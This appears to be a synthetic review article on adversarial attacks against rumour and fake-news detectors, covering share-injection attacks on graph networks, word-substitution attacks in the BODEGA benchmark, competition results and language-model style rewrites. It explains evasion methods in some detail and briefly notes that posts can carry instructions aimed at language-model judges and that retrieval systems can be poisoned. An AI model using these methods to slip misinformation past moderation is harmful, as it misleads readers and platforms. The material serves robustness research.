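# Adversarial attacks on rumour and fake-news detectors

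## How rumour and fake-news detectors work and how they are attacked

Rumour and fake-news detectors are programs that sort social-media posts and news articles by how likely they are to be false. Developers train them on old posts with recorded verdicts, then run them on new ones to label them or rank them for human review. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the data a detector takes in, made to produce a wrong verdict. People who spread false claims have a motive to attack detectors, and researchers attack them in the laboratory to test how much interference they can withstand.

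*Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (Sattarov and Choi, 2025) defines a rumour as widely circulating information that is "unverified or of uncertain origin", so a rumour can turn out to be true. However, the paper then defines the detection task as a function $f: T \to \{0,1\}$ in which 0 stands for a rumour and 1 for true information, which treats all rumours as false. Some datasets narrow the term in the same way. It is safer to use the broader sense, in which a rumour is a claim that was unverified when it spread. Fake news is false or misleading information in the form of news. Politicians have stretched the term to cover reporting they dislike, but in the detection literature it usually means an article or post that a dataset labels as false. A detector is the trained classifier $f$, and much the same designs are used for both rumours and fake news.

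### Verdicts from correlated signals

Training adjusts a detector until its outputs match the verdicts recorded in the training data. The detector can use any feature that accompanies falsehood in that data, such as excited punctuation, a missing source, doubtful replies, or sharers with a poor record. It does not have to find out whether a claim is true, and most detectors never check claims against facts about the world.

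In *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT 3.5, a general-purpose language model, a report of a 47-vehicle pile-up on a Chinese motorway. When asked directly whether the report was credible, the model returned only a statement that it could not verify news events. When asked to estimate credibility from writing style and common sense, it included the same disclaimer but labelled the report "Real", on the grounds that it gave a time, a place and casualty figures in the manner of an ordinary accident notice. The label happened to be correct, but a false report could include invented details of the same kind.

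Liu and colleagues also removed from their test data the stories whose facts GPT 3.5 already contained, so that it could not recall the answer instead of inferring it. On the remaining stories, their method beat several trained detectors by 3.2 to 7.7 per cent, so signals of this kind do carry information. But the link between signal and falsehood holds only while nobody has a reason to break it, and it can weaken even without an attacker. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026), a paper on language-model detectors, notes in its review of the field that both text-based and propagation-based methods get worse when topics or spreading patterns change.

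### One post, three detectors

Suppose an account posts this false claim about an imaginary town: "BREAKING!!! Lab finds cyanide in Marlow Bridge tap water and the council is hiding it. Share before they delete this." Some people reply in alarm, one asks for a source, and another links to normal test results from the water company. Thirty accounts share the post.

A text classifier takes in only the words. A language model such as BERT, which earlier training on large amounts of text has prepared for the purpose, turns the post into a vector $x$, a list of several hundred numbers. The last layer computes a score

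$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Above some threshold, say 0.5, the detector outputs "fake". In the water post the alarm word, the exclamation marks and the plea to share probably all push the score up. The same cyanide story in the flat prose of a local newspaper gives a different vector and perhaps a different verdict.

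A propagation-tree model takes in the conversation as well. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (Tao, Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a version in which the original post is the root of the tree, each reply is a node below the message it answers, and BERT supplies a vector for each message. The model passes information both up and down the branches and computes its verdict from the result. A reply linking to normal test results can therefore raise the suspicion score of the post above it. The design requires somebody to reply first. Tao and colleagues dropped posts without replies from their datasets, so their results do not cover the first minutes of a rumour.

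A user-post graph has a node for each account and each post, with an edge joining an account to every post it has shared. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, built one from Twitter data on stories rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. It had 581 posts, 276,277 accounts and 1,074,890 edges, and each account had a vector computed from its earlier tweets. In such a graph, the water post would be one node with thirty edges, and whatever those thirty accounts had shared before would affect the detector's verdict on it.

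The model that works on such a graph is a graph neural network, or GNN. It updates the vector of each node from the vectors of the node's neighbours, several times over. For a post $v$, Wang and colleagues write the rule as

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\left(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\left(h_u^{(l-1)} : (u,v) \in E\right)\right).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the post's vector after $l$ rounds, $E$ is the set of edges, and $u$ runs over the accounts that shared the post. The function AGG combines the accounts' vectors into one, for example by taking their mean. The operator $\oplus$ joins the result to the post's previous vector, either by adding the two or by placing them end to end, and $\sigma$ is again a non-linear function. The same rule updates each account's vector from the posts it has shared. After one round, a post's vector contains information about the accounts that shared it. After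 two, it also contains information about the other posts those accounts shared, so a stranger's post can affect how the detector classifies this one.

GNNs differ mainly in how they aggregate. GraphSAGE, in its common form, takes a plain mean or something close to it. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses weights that the shape of the graph fixes in advance, and designers apply it to propagation trees too. In matrix form, as *Rumor Detection with Self-supervised Learning on Texts and Social Graph* (2022) gives it,

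$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(D^{-1/2}\hat{A}D^{-1/2}H^{(l-1)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

The rows of $H$ are the node vectors, $\hat{A}$ records which nodes are connected (counting each node as its own neighbour), and $W$ holds the learned weights. $D$ contains each node's number of connections, and its two factors scale the sums down so that nodes with many connections do not dominate. The last step, called the readout, produces a single vector for the source post.

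In a simplified example of this averaging, each account's vector is a single number, the proportion of its past shares that were fake. Early on, three accounts with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have shared the water post, so the mean is 0.8. If a fourth account with a value of 0 shares it, the mean drops to 0.6, even though the post's text is unchanged. Once thirty accounts averaging 0.8 have shared the post, one such clean account lowers the mean only to 0.77, and the attacker needs ten to reach 0.6. Real vectors are longer and the weights are learned, so actual detectors will not behave this neatly, but the attack by Wang and colleagues exploits the same tendency.

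Designers also combine these inputs. *Rumor Detection with a novel graph neural network approach* (2024), for example, joins a user-post graph to a propagation tree. It is often hard to tell how much each input contributes to a hybrid detector's results, so a detector described as "graph-based" may rely on wording more than its name suggests. *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026), drawing on an earlier survey, lists the lack of controlled tests that isolate the graph's contribution as an open problem.

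### Detectors built on large language models

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys detectors that use large language models (LLMs) in several roles. Some use the LLM only to prepare data, for example by rewriting training articles in other styles or simulating replies that have not arrived yet. Others use it to produce the label itself, along with reasons. Retrieval-based systems first fetch documents relevant to the claim. Agentic systems split the claim into parts, search for information on each and combine the findings.

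Unlike other detectors, retrieval and agentic systems check claims. They can be attacked too, though at different points. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who plant false documents where the system will search, or who push good evidence down the search ranking. An LLM judge is also vulnerable because it receives its instructions and the suspect post in the same stream of text, so a post can include instructions to the judge.

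LLMs are also inconsistent when used alone. Tao and colleagues found that some models scored cautiously and others leniently, so they fed the LLM's scores into a GNN instead of relying on them directly. In one of their examples, a true report about the Germanwings air crash, the LLM's estimated probability of a rumour fell as replies were added one at a time to the original post. The score moved in the right direction, but it changed because of what other people wrote, while the post itself stayed the same.

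### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a detector that is already trained. Examples include rewording the water post, adding calming replies or having a respectable-looking account share it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which the detector will learn, by inserting examples or by changing existing ones or their labels. A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, perhaps a particular arrangement of replies, and later adds the same pattern to a post to trigger an error. A backdoor therefore requires control over both training and test data, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute.

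Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate which change would move the score most. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs. These may be numerical scores, which show whether a change helped even slightly, or only labels, which show no effect until the verdict flips. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, typically of the architecture but not the parameters.

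Attacks described as "grey-box" can still assume that the attacker knows a lot. Wang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows what type of GNN the platform runs and can see the whole graph, including the features and labels of posts and accounts. They argue that social-media data is public and that an attacker could infer the rest. That may be true, but an outsider would first have to collect the sharing histories of a great many accounts.

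An attacker without access to the real detector can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, develop an attack against it, and then try that attack on the target. NIST calls this transfer and notes that separately trained models often learn overlapping decision boundaries. This is plausible for rumour detectors, because two models trained on the same dataset are likely to learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

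Older work on text used a simpler scheme. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sorted attacks by the unit they change (characters, words or sentences) and by whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. The second distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because only one wrong answer is possible.

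### Budgets and success rates

An attacker who could change everything would always win, so experiments set an attack budget. For text, the budget might be the number of words the attacker may change. *MALCOM* (2020), a study of machine-written comments, uses the ratio of malicious comments to existing ones, so adding eight malicious comments to twenty existing ones gives a ratio of 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues cap both the number of accounts the attacker controls and the number of new shares each account may make. In their PolitiFact experiment, the attacker had 100 cheap accounts limited to one new share each, 50 better-established accounts limited to three each, and 20 accounts with long, clean records limited to five each.

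The usual measure of the result is the success rate, the proportion of target posts that the detector misclassifies after the attack:

$$SR = \frac{1}{|V_T|}\sum_{v \in V_T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(v') \neq y_v\right].$$

Here $V_T$ is the set of targets, $v'$ is a post after the attack, $y_v$ is its recorded verdict, and the bracket is 1 when the detector's verdict on $v'$ differs from $y_v$ and 0 when they match. This definition also counts posts that the detector got wrong before the attack, unless the experimenter picks only targets that it first got right. If the recorded verdict is wrong, a correct answer from the detector counts as a successful attack.

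Accuracy on clean data, meaning data nobody has attacked, is a poor guide to any of this. Wang and colleagues trained three surrogate detectors on the PolitiFact graph and attacked each with coordinated accounts:

| Detector | Accuracy on clean data | Success rate on fake target posts, random added shares | Success rate on fake target posts, coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.7% | 45% | 92% |
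| GAT | 86.0% | 14% | 33% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.3% | 13% | 28% |

The GCN and the GAT are almost equally accurate on clean data, yet the attack succeeded nearly three times as often against the GCN. GraphSAGE, the least accurate of the three, was the most resistant. Random shares had a 14 per cent success rate against the GAT, but they may have had no effect, because a detector with 86 per cent accuracy makes about that many mistakes with no attacker present.

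### What must survive the attack

The formula for the success rate treats $y_v$ as fixed, which is reasonable only if the attacked post still makes the same false claim. An attacker who changes "Lab finds cyanide" to "Lab finds no cyanide" alters the verdict, but gains nothing because the new verdict is correct. NIST notes that attacks on text must preserve its meaning, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can often alter pixels by amounts that nobody sees. Readers can see every substituted word in a text.

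Besides preserving the false claim's meaning, an attack must let the claim reach people and persuade them. A rewrite fails if it is so clumsy that readers scroll past it or so hedged that it alarms nobody. Wei and colleagues list semantic preservation, persuasive effect and evasion of the detector among the criteria for judging attacks on content. Published experiments are much better at measuring evasion than persuasion, which requires human readers. In attacks through replies, a reply that makes the conversation look settled to the detector might also convince readers that the claim is false. Attacks through shares avoid this problem because they leave the text unchanged, though the accounts involved may attract suspicion.

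### Signals an outsider can and cannot alter

Wording is the easiest thing to change for whoever writes the post. Adding replies is only slightly harder, because on most platforms anyone can do it. *CogniDir* (2025), a study of malicious comments, treats the two as separate attack surfaces because only the publisher controls the text, while the comment section is open to everyone. Shares are also easy to add if the attacker already has accounts. Wang and colleagues let their attacker add shares but not remove any, because a platform's database may keep a record of a share after the user has deleted it.

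An attacker cannot change other people's past behaviour, such as the histories of the thirty accounts that have already shared the water post, or the reply that links to the test results. This protection is limited, though, because the attacker can add new neighbours whose histories look good, either by building such accounts over time or by hiring them. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, automated accounts are cheap and have little influence, while paid people with long, credible profiles are expensive and have a lot.

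Wang and colleagues consider propagation trees impractical targets because an attacker would need many accounts to share the post, and simple outlier checks would catch them. This seems right for a detector that uses only the shape of the tree, but it is less convincing for one that also uses the text of the replies, since a few well-chosen sentences could affect its output more than a large number of shares.

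### Learning to attack and training to resist

Several attacks use reinforcement learning to search for the best use of a budget. In this method, a program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. For Wang and colleagues, the state is the current graph together with the detector, and each action adds one share by a controlled account. The episode ends when the budget is used up, with a reward of +1 if the detector misclassifies the target post and −1 if it does not.

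The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked examples with their original labels. According to NIST, stronger attacks during training make the model more resilient, but they usually lower its accuracy on clean data and require much more computation.

The attacker and the defender both learn from imperfect information. The attacker's reward comes from a detector's output, and if that detector is a surrogate, the reward may not predict the real target's output well. The defender's labels come from recorded verdicts about the claims. If the record wrongly lists the water post as true, adversarial training will teach the detector to keep classifying it as true however the attacker rewords it.

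## Small wording changes in the BODEGA tests

The simplest evasion attack changes a few words of a post. By 2023 researchers had tried it on fake-news detectors several times, but almost every team used a different dataset, detector and method, so their results were hard to compare. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) set up a common test called BODEGA and used it to run eight existing attacks against four detectors.

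BODEGA has four tasks, each with about 400 texts to attack. The average lengths in the table come from a follow-up study, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024).

| Task | What the detector receives | What counts as non-credible | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | The sentence uses a propaganda technique | 24 words |
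| Fact-checking | A claim with passages from Wikipedia | The passages refute the claim | 41 words |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and its replies, joined into one text | The opening post is a rumour | 320 words |
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | The article's source is hyperpartisan | 709 words |

Only the fact-checking detector has evidence to compare a claim with. The others classify text by its wording. The news labels describe the outlet, so an accurate article from a partisan site still counts as non-credible. The rumour detectors were trained on threads about five events and attacked using threads about a sixth, the 2015 Charlie Hebdo shooting. Some rumour labels came from automatic text matching, which can introduce errors.

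The smallest detector is a BiLSTM, a network of about a million parameters that processes text in both directions. The researchers trained it from scratch. The other three are BERT and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model. The researchers fine-tuned these, which means they trained the existing models further as classifiers for each task.

The attacker knows the general architecture, has the training data and can send unlimited queries, receiving a numerical score for each. BODEGA runs each attack in two versions. In the untargeted version, any change of verdict counts as a success, even one that corrects the detector's mistake. The targeted version is closer to what someone spreading false claims would want. It uses only non-credible texts that the detector had correctly flagged, and the attacker has to get them accepted as credible.

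### How an attack finds the word to change

BERT-ATTACK had the best results on most tasks. It hides each word of the text in turn, queries the detector, and ranks the words by how much hiding them changes the detector's score. Starting with the top-ranked word, it uses BERT to propose substitutes that fit the sentence and queries the detector with each one. If a substitute changes the verdict, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most weakened the original verdict and moves on to the next word. The attack uses BERT to propose substitutes whatever model the detector uses.

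Most of the other attacks also replace words, but choose them differently. DeepWordBug instead swaps or deletes letters so that an important word becomes one the detector does not recognise. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts and combines the most promising ones. SCPN paraphrases whole sentences without using the detector's scores.

One target in the propaganda task was a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to say that the Trump administration was firm with Russia. The BiLSTM classified it as propaganda with 94.76 per cent confidence. BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions and finally replaced "Despite", a word that has little to do with propaganda, with "Given". The BiLSTM then classified the sentence as free of propaganda with 54.65 per cent confidence, although it still contained "hysteria".

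### The score and what it hides

BODEGA gives each edited text a score that is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{score} = C \times S \times L, \qquad L = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The confusion score $C$ is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity $S$ is rated from 0 to 1 by BLEURT, a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences. Character similarity $L$ depends on the Levenshtein distance $\mathrm{lev}(a,b)$, the smallest number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the original text $a$ into the edited text $b$.

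The "Despite" sentence has 131 characters, and changing "Despite" to "Given" takes six character edits, so $L = 1 - 6/131 \approx 0.95$. With a hypothetical BLEURT rating of 0.80 for the two sentences, the score would be $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts, with failures counting as 0.

Attacks with similar average scores can produce very different results. On hyperpartisan news, the word-replacement attacks BAE and PWWS scored 0.36 and 0.37. PWWS changed the verdict on 79 per cent of articles and BAE on only 60 per cent, but BAE's edits stayed closer to the original meaning. Text length also affects the score. The six character edits that lowered the propaganda sentence's character similarity by 5 per cent would lower that of a 700-word article by less than 0.2 per cent.

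A more serious problem is that a fluent edit can change the claim's meaning. One fact-checking example paired the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986 with evidence confirming the date. BERT-ATTACK changed the year to 1987, which made the claim false. Only one character changed, so character similarity was almost perfect, and the edit was among the 20 highest-scoring in its task. If the detector accepted the original claim and rejected the edited one, it was right both times, but BODEGA recorded a successful attack.

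### Results by task and detector

The table shows how often BERT-ATTACK got a caught text accepted as credible, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 94% (50) | 79% (100) | 85% (94) | 78% (110) |
| Fact-checking | 85% (123) | 62% (207) | 76% (254) | 80% (174) |
| Rumours | 95% (131) | 69% (366) | 93% (259) | 100% (202) |
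| Hyperpartisan news | 96% (565) | 95% (754) | 95% (762) | 55% (2,313) |

Przybyła and colleagues call rumour detection the hardest task to attack, but this is true only of the untargeted tests, in which BERT-ATTACK changed between 44 and 79 per cent of verdicts on rumour threads. They suggest that the attacker has to change many replies because each one carries its own clue about credibility. The same attack did much better in the targeted tests, which used rumours that the detector had caught. Class balance may explain the difference. Only about a third of the threads in the dataset are rumours, so an uncertain detector will tend to label a thread "not a rumour", which makes it easier to change verdicts in that direction. The propaganda data has a similar imbalance, and BERT-ATTACK also did better in the targeted tests there.

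A long text gives the attacker more words to try, and one word can often be changed without losing the text's message. In an article of more than 400 words about the Syrian army retaking Aleppo, BERT-ATTACK changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in one sentence. The detail is wrong, but the article's argument is the same. Long texts also take more queries to attack, because BERT-ATTACK needs roughly one per word just to rank the words before it tries any substitutes.

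The attacker in the BODEGA tests can make unlimited queries and receives a numerical score for each one, so it can combine wording changes that each shift the score slightly but would not flip the verdict separately. The genetic algorithm used about 4,500 queries per article in its targeted attack on BERT. On a real platform, an account that submitted thousands of versions of one article would be easy to notice.

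### The CheckThat! 2024 competition

The BODEGA researchers and colleagues turned the benchmark into a competition called InCrediblAE, held as Task 6 of the CheckThat! lab. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. Six teams attacked three detectors in five domains, the four BODEGA tasks plus tweets containing COVID-19 misinformation. Two of the detectors were the BiLSTM and BERT. The third was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which the organisers had adversarially trained on edits made by BERT-ATTACK and revealed only a week before the deadline.

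The OpenFact team won with an average score of 0.75, against 0.43 for BERT-ATTACK. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's chain of attacks, in which a second method takes over when the first one fails. The team also changed how the attack ranks words. Its version tries 36 substitutes for each word, instead of hiding the word, and ranks words by the best result, because a word whose removal matters little may still have one very effective replacement. If one replacement is not enough, the attack changes two words, then three, up to seven. After the first round it also drops the filter that rules out some substitutes.

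The adversarially trained RoBERTa resisted some attacks much better than BERT did, but was little or no better against others. On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 70 per cent of texts against BERT and 32 per cent against RoBERTa. Success rates fell about as much for two teams whose attacks had played no part in the training, from 68 to 26 per cent for TurQUaz and from 97 to 54 per cent for Palöri. OpenFact's rate fell only from 97 to 93 per cent. On fact-checking, BERT-ATTACK's success rate rose slightly, from 77 per cent against BERT to 79 per cent against RoBERTa, while that of a team called SINAI fell from 97 to 50 per cent. It is unclear how much the training explains these differences, because the organisers did not report results for a RoBERTa without it.

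The organisers then checked whether the successful edits had preserved the meaning of the texts. They took 100 edits from each team, all from fact-checking attacks on RoBERTa, and had one participant and one organiser judge each pair of texts. A third person settled disagreements. The table's last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of edits that preserved the meaning, which estimates how often an attack both succeeded and preserved the meaning.

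| Team | Average score in the competition | Success on fact-checking | Successful edits that kept the meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two leading teams did worst with the human judges. BLEURT gave TextTrojaners' edits an average similarity of 0.84, yet the judges accepted only 7 in 100. That team's attack chose words that fitted the context, even if they changed the meaning, and sometimes deleted words. OpenFact's edits often changed times and places. Such changes do the most damage in fact-checking, so these percentages probably overstate the problem for news articles or propaganda.

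SINAI replaced letters with lookalike characters, such as the digit 1 for a lower-case L. These edits leave a word looking nearly the same to a person but give the detector an unusual token. The judges liked them, but a platform could remove much of their effect by converting the characters back to ordinary letters before classification.

### Language models as editors, with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues designed TREPAT, the attack in their follow-up study, because the competition entries used thousands of queries and preserved meaning poorly. TREPAT splits the text into fragments and has a small language model rephrase each one several times. A rephrasing usually changes more than necessary, so TREPAT breaks it into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in". It applies these one at a time, queries the detector, and keeps the five best versions at each step. A simpler variant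 uses the complete rephrasings.

The researchers allowed 50 queries per text because outside estimates put social-media posting limits at 10 to 100 posts a day. The table compares the success rates of untargeted attacks on BERT. The column with no query limit comes from the original BODEGA tests.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, separate changes |
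|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 44% | 5% | 17% | 14% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 0% | 30% | 19% |

BERT-ATTACK's success rate on news articles fell from 96 per cent to zero because it ran out of queries while still ranking words. A version that skipped the ranking and picked words at random succeeded 11 per cent of the time. TREPAT did better because each query tested a phrase that a language model had already rated as plausible, but it still failed on most articles and on more than four in five rumour threads. Limiting queries is therefore a defence, at least against an attacker who has no surrogate model to practise on. An attacker with a good surrogate can make as many queries as needed in private, but these experiments did not measure how well the resulting edits transfer to the target detector.

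TREPAT still needs the detector's numerical scores, which ordinary users of a platform rarely see. The researchers kept this requirement so that platforms could use the tool for testing but attackers could not easily use it. *Toward a Safer Web*, a 2025 paper on multilingual misinformation, criticises attack research for assuming access to scores and ignoring query limits. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) needs only a yes or no from the detector. One language-model agent rewrites the claim, and another improves the instructions for rewriting. The method outperformed earlier black-box attacks on four systems that check claims against evidence, two of them commercial. Simplifying the text before classification lowered the attack's success rate on all four.

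### Whether larger detectors are easier to fool

The best-known BODEGA result is that attacks on Gemma were "up to 27% more successful" than attacks on BERT. The figure comes from a single comparison in targeted fact-checking, where the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. The table gives the highest score any attack reached in each setting, with the BERT score first and the Gemma 7B score second. The last column uses the 50-query results from the TREPAT study.

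| Task | Targeted | Untargeted | Untargeted, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| Fact-checking | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.30 |
| Rumours | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.21 |

Gemma 7B was the more vulnerable of the two in seven of the twelve comparisons, often by a small margin. It was clearly more resistant on hyperpartisan news, and the order on fact-checking reversed when the attacker used a different method and had only 50 queries. The models also differed in more than size, because the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a technique that adjusts fewer parameters. The results support only the conclusion that a larger and more accurate detector is not reliably safer.

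The results also suggest that larger models are better at resisting character changes. In targeted fact-checking, DeepWordBug's character changes fooled the BiLSTM on 64 per cent of texts, BERT on 27 per cent, Gemma 2B on 8 per cent and Gemma 7B on 3 per cent. The pattern was similar for rumours, though the attack still fooled Gemma 7B on 31 per cent of threads. This may be because the larger models' original training data contained more misspellings.

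Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, improved the TextTrojaners attack and reported a success rate above 99 per cent against older detectors (the BiLSTM, BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa). Gemma 7B, released in 2024, is the largest detector in the BODEGA results described here. It was a fine-tuned classifier that returned a label, unlike a 2026 language model that searches for evidence and reasons about a post. Such a model would probably cope with misspellings, but the BODEGA scores don't show how often a well-chosen synonym would change its verdict. One of the newer defences that Wei and colleagues describe trains a detector to represent a text and its attacked version in the same way.

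### Whether the edits still serve the misinformation

Many of these successes would arguably be useless to an attacker. BERT-ATTACK produced phrases such as "they knows nothing" and replaced the name of the *Guardian* newspaper with "forward". TREPAT added "1986 american movie" to a sentence that already described the film as American. It also tended to replace crude language with euphemisms, which look out of place in an angry post.

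The original BODEGA study checked 80 edits by hand, the 20 highest-scoring from each task. It found that 82.5 per cent kept enough of the meaning for the credibility label to remain correct. This was true of all 20 propaganda edits, 19 news edits, 15 fact-checking edits and 12 rumour edits. These were the best edits of a strong attack on the weakest detector, so the typical edit is probably worse. In the TREPAT study, two linguists compared its edits with those of the best rival attack. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the task. They rated its edits about as natural as its rivals' overall, but less natural on fact-checking. These comparisons don't show how many of TREPAT's edits were good enough to publish.

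So the objection is right about many individual successes, especially in fact-checking. But an attacker doesn't need to preserve the exact meaning. If an edit to the water post changed "cyanide" to "arsenic", a judge would mark the meaning as changed, yet the post would be just as false and alarming. An attacker also needs only one usable version of a post, so they can discard successful edits that are clumsy. At OpenFact's rate of 11 per cent, they would reject about eight edits for each one they kept, and every rejected edit would already have used queries.

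None of these studies measured whether readers believed or shared the edited texts. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues point out that people may ignore a message with oddly shaped letters or distorted wording. Human moderators may notice the same signs, so the BODEGA researchers recommend using detectors to decide what moderators look at first and leaving the final decision to a person. This works only if the edited post still scores high enough to reach a moderator.

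## Rewriting an article's tone and style with language models

The attacks in the BODEGA tests change a few words at a time and query the detector after each change. An attacker with a language model can instead rewrite a whole article in a different tone, using one general instruction and without querying the detector. The rewrite should keep every factual claim, so if the detector's classification changes, it must depend on something other than those claims.

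### How tone becomes a shortcut

Here is a harmless story from Marlow Bridge, the town in the water post, in two tones:

- "Unbelievable! The town clock has been ten minutes slow since March, and the council STILL hasn't fixed it!"
- "The town clock has been ten minutes slow since March. The council has not fixed it."

Both versions make the same two claims, so they are either both true or both false. Suppose that 80 per cent of the fake articles in a training set sound excited, but only 20 per cent of the real ones do. A detector that uses only tone will be right 80 per cent of the time on this data, so training will teach it to rely on tone. It might compute the score $p = \sigma(3t - 1.5)$, where $t$ runs from 0 for calm to 1 for excited. If the first version has $t = 0.9$ and the second has $t = 0.1$, the detector will score them 0.77 and 0.23 and label them "fake" and "real" respectively.

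If attackers then swap the tones, so that most fake articles are calm and most real ones excited, the same detector will be right only 20 per cent of the time. An accuracy far below 50 per cent therefore suggests that the attack has reversed a shortcut the detector relied on, because a detector that had only lost its useful information would be guessing and score about 50 per cent.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, created such reversals by sorting existing datasets. In one arrangement, false items were mostly negative and true ones mostly positive in the training data, and the reverse in the test data. On PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours, a detector based on DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) was 31 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent after training on a random sample of the same size. Accuracy fell only from 90 to 85 per cent on PolitiFact, and it rose on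 GossipCop, a set of celebrity stories. In the full PHEME data, true and false items have a similar mix of tones. The experiment shows that a detector will use tone when tone predicts the label, but not that every dataset teaches it to.

### Publisher styles and SheepDog

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) introduced the style attack in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the American tabloid *National Enquirer*. Most later studies reuse their three datasets, each half real and half fake: PolitiFact (450 political articles), GossipCop (7,916) and LUN (7,500, mostly political, with satire, hoaxes and propaganda counted as fake). A fifth of each dataset is used for testing, so the PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles.

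The studies mostly report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake articles. The F1 score for each class is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of articles the detector assigns to that class that belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of articles in the class that it identifies. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage, before and after rewriting.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
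|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on original articles | 87 → 76 | 74 → 71 | 82 → 52 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 70 → 42 | 56 → 40 | 80 → 60 |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 63 → 33 | 54 → 26 | 71 → 33 |
| SheepDog | 88 → 81 | 76 → 74 | 93 → 86 |

A zero-shot model judges the article from an instruction, without training for the task. SheepDog is the researchers' own defence, a RoBERTa model they trained on rewritten articles. The study's best-known figure, a fall of "up to 38%", is the 38-point drop for LLaMA2-13B on LUN. The largest drop for a trained detector was 32 points, also on LUN.

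Wu and colleagues suggest that LUN leads detectors to learn the styles of particular publishers and of particular kinds of fake news. They write that LUN's training and test articles come from different publishers, which would explain why SheepDog beat RoBERTa by 11 points even on unaltered articles. However, they describe their split of LUN as random, and a random split would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

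The test also rewrites real articles as tabloid stories, so its result combines false articles that the detector missed with true ones that it wrongly flagged, as in BODEGA's untargeted tests. A spreader of false news has little reason to rewrite real articles this way, though someone might do it to discredit genuine reporting.

To check that rewriting preserved the claims, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim from one version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it. GPT-3.5 judged the claim supported in 86 to 89 per cent of pairs. This is only moderate evidence, because GPT-3.5 was judging its own rewrites, and the check covered the sober rewrites made for training, not the CNN and *Enquirer* versions. In one training example, the original stated that photos showed a politician's daughter smoking marijuana, and the rewrite added "allegedly", which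 weakened the claim.

### Sentiment in the AdSent study

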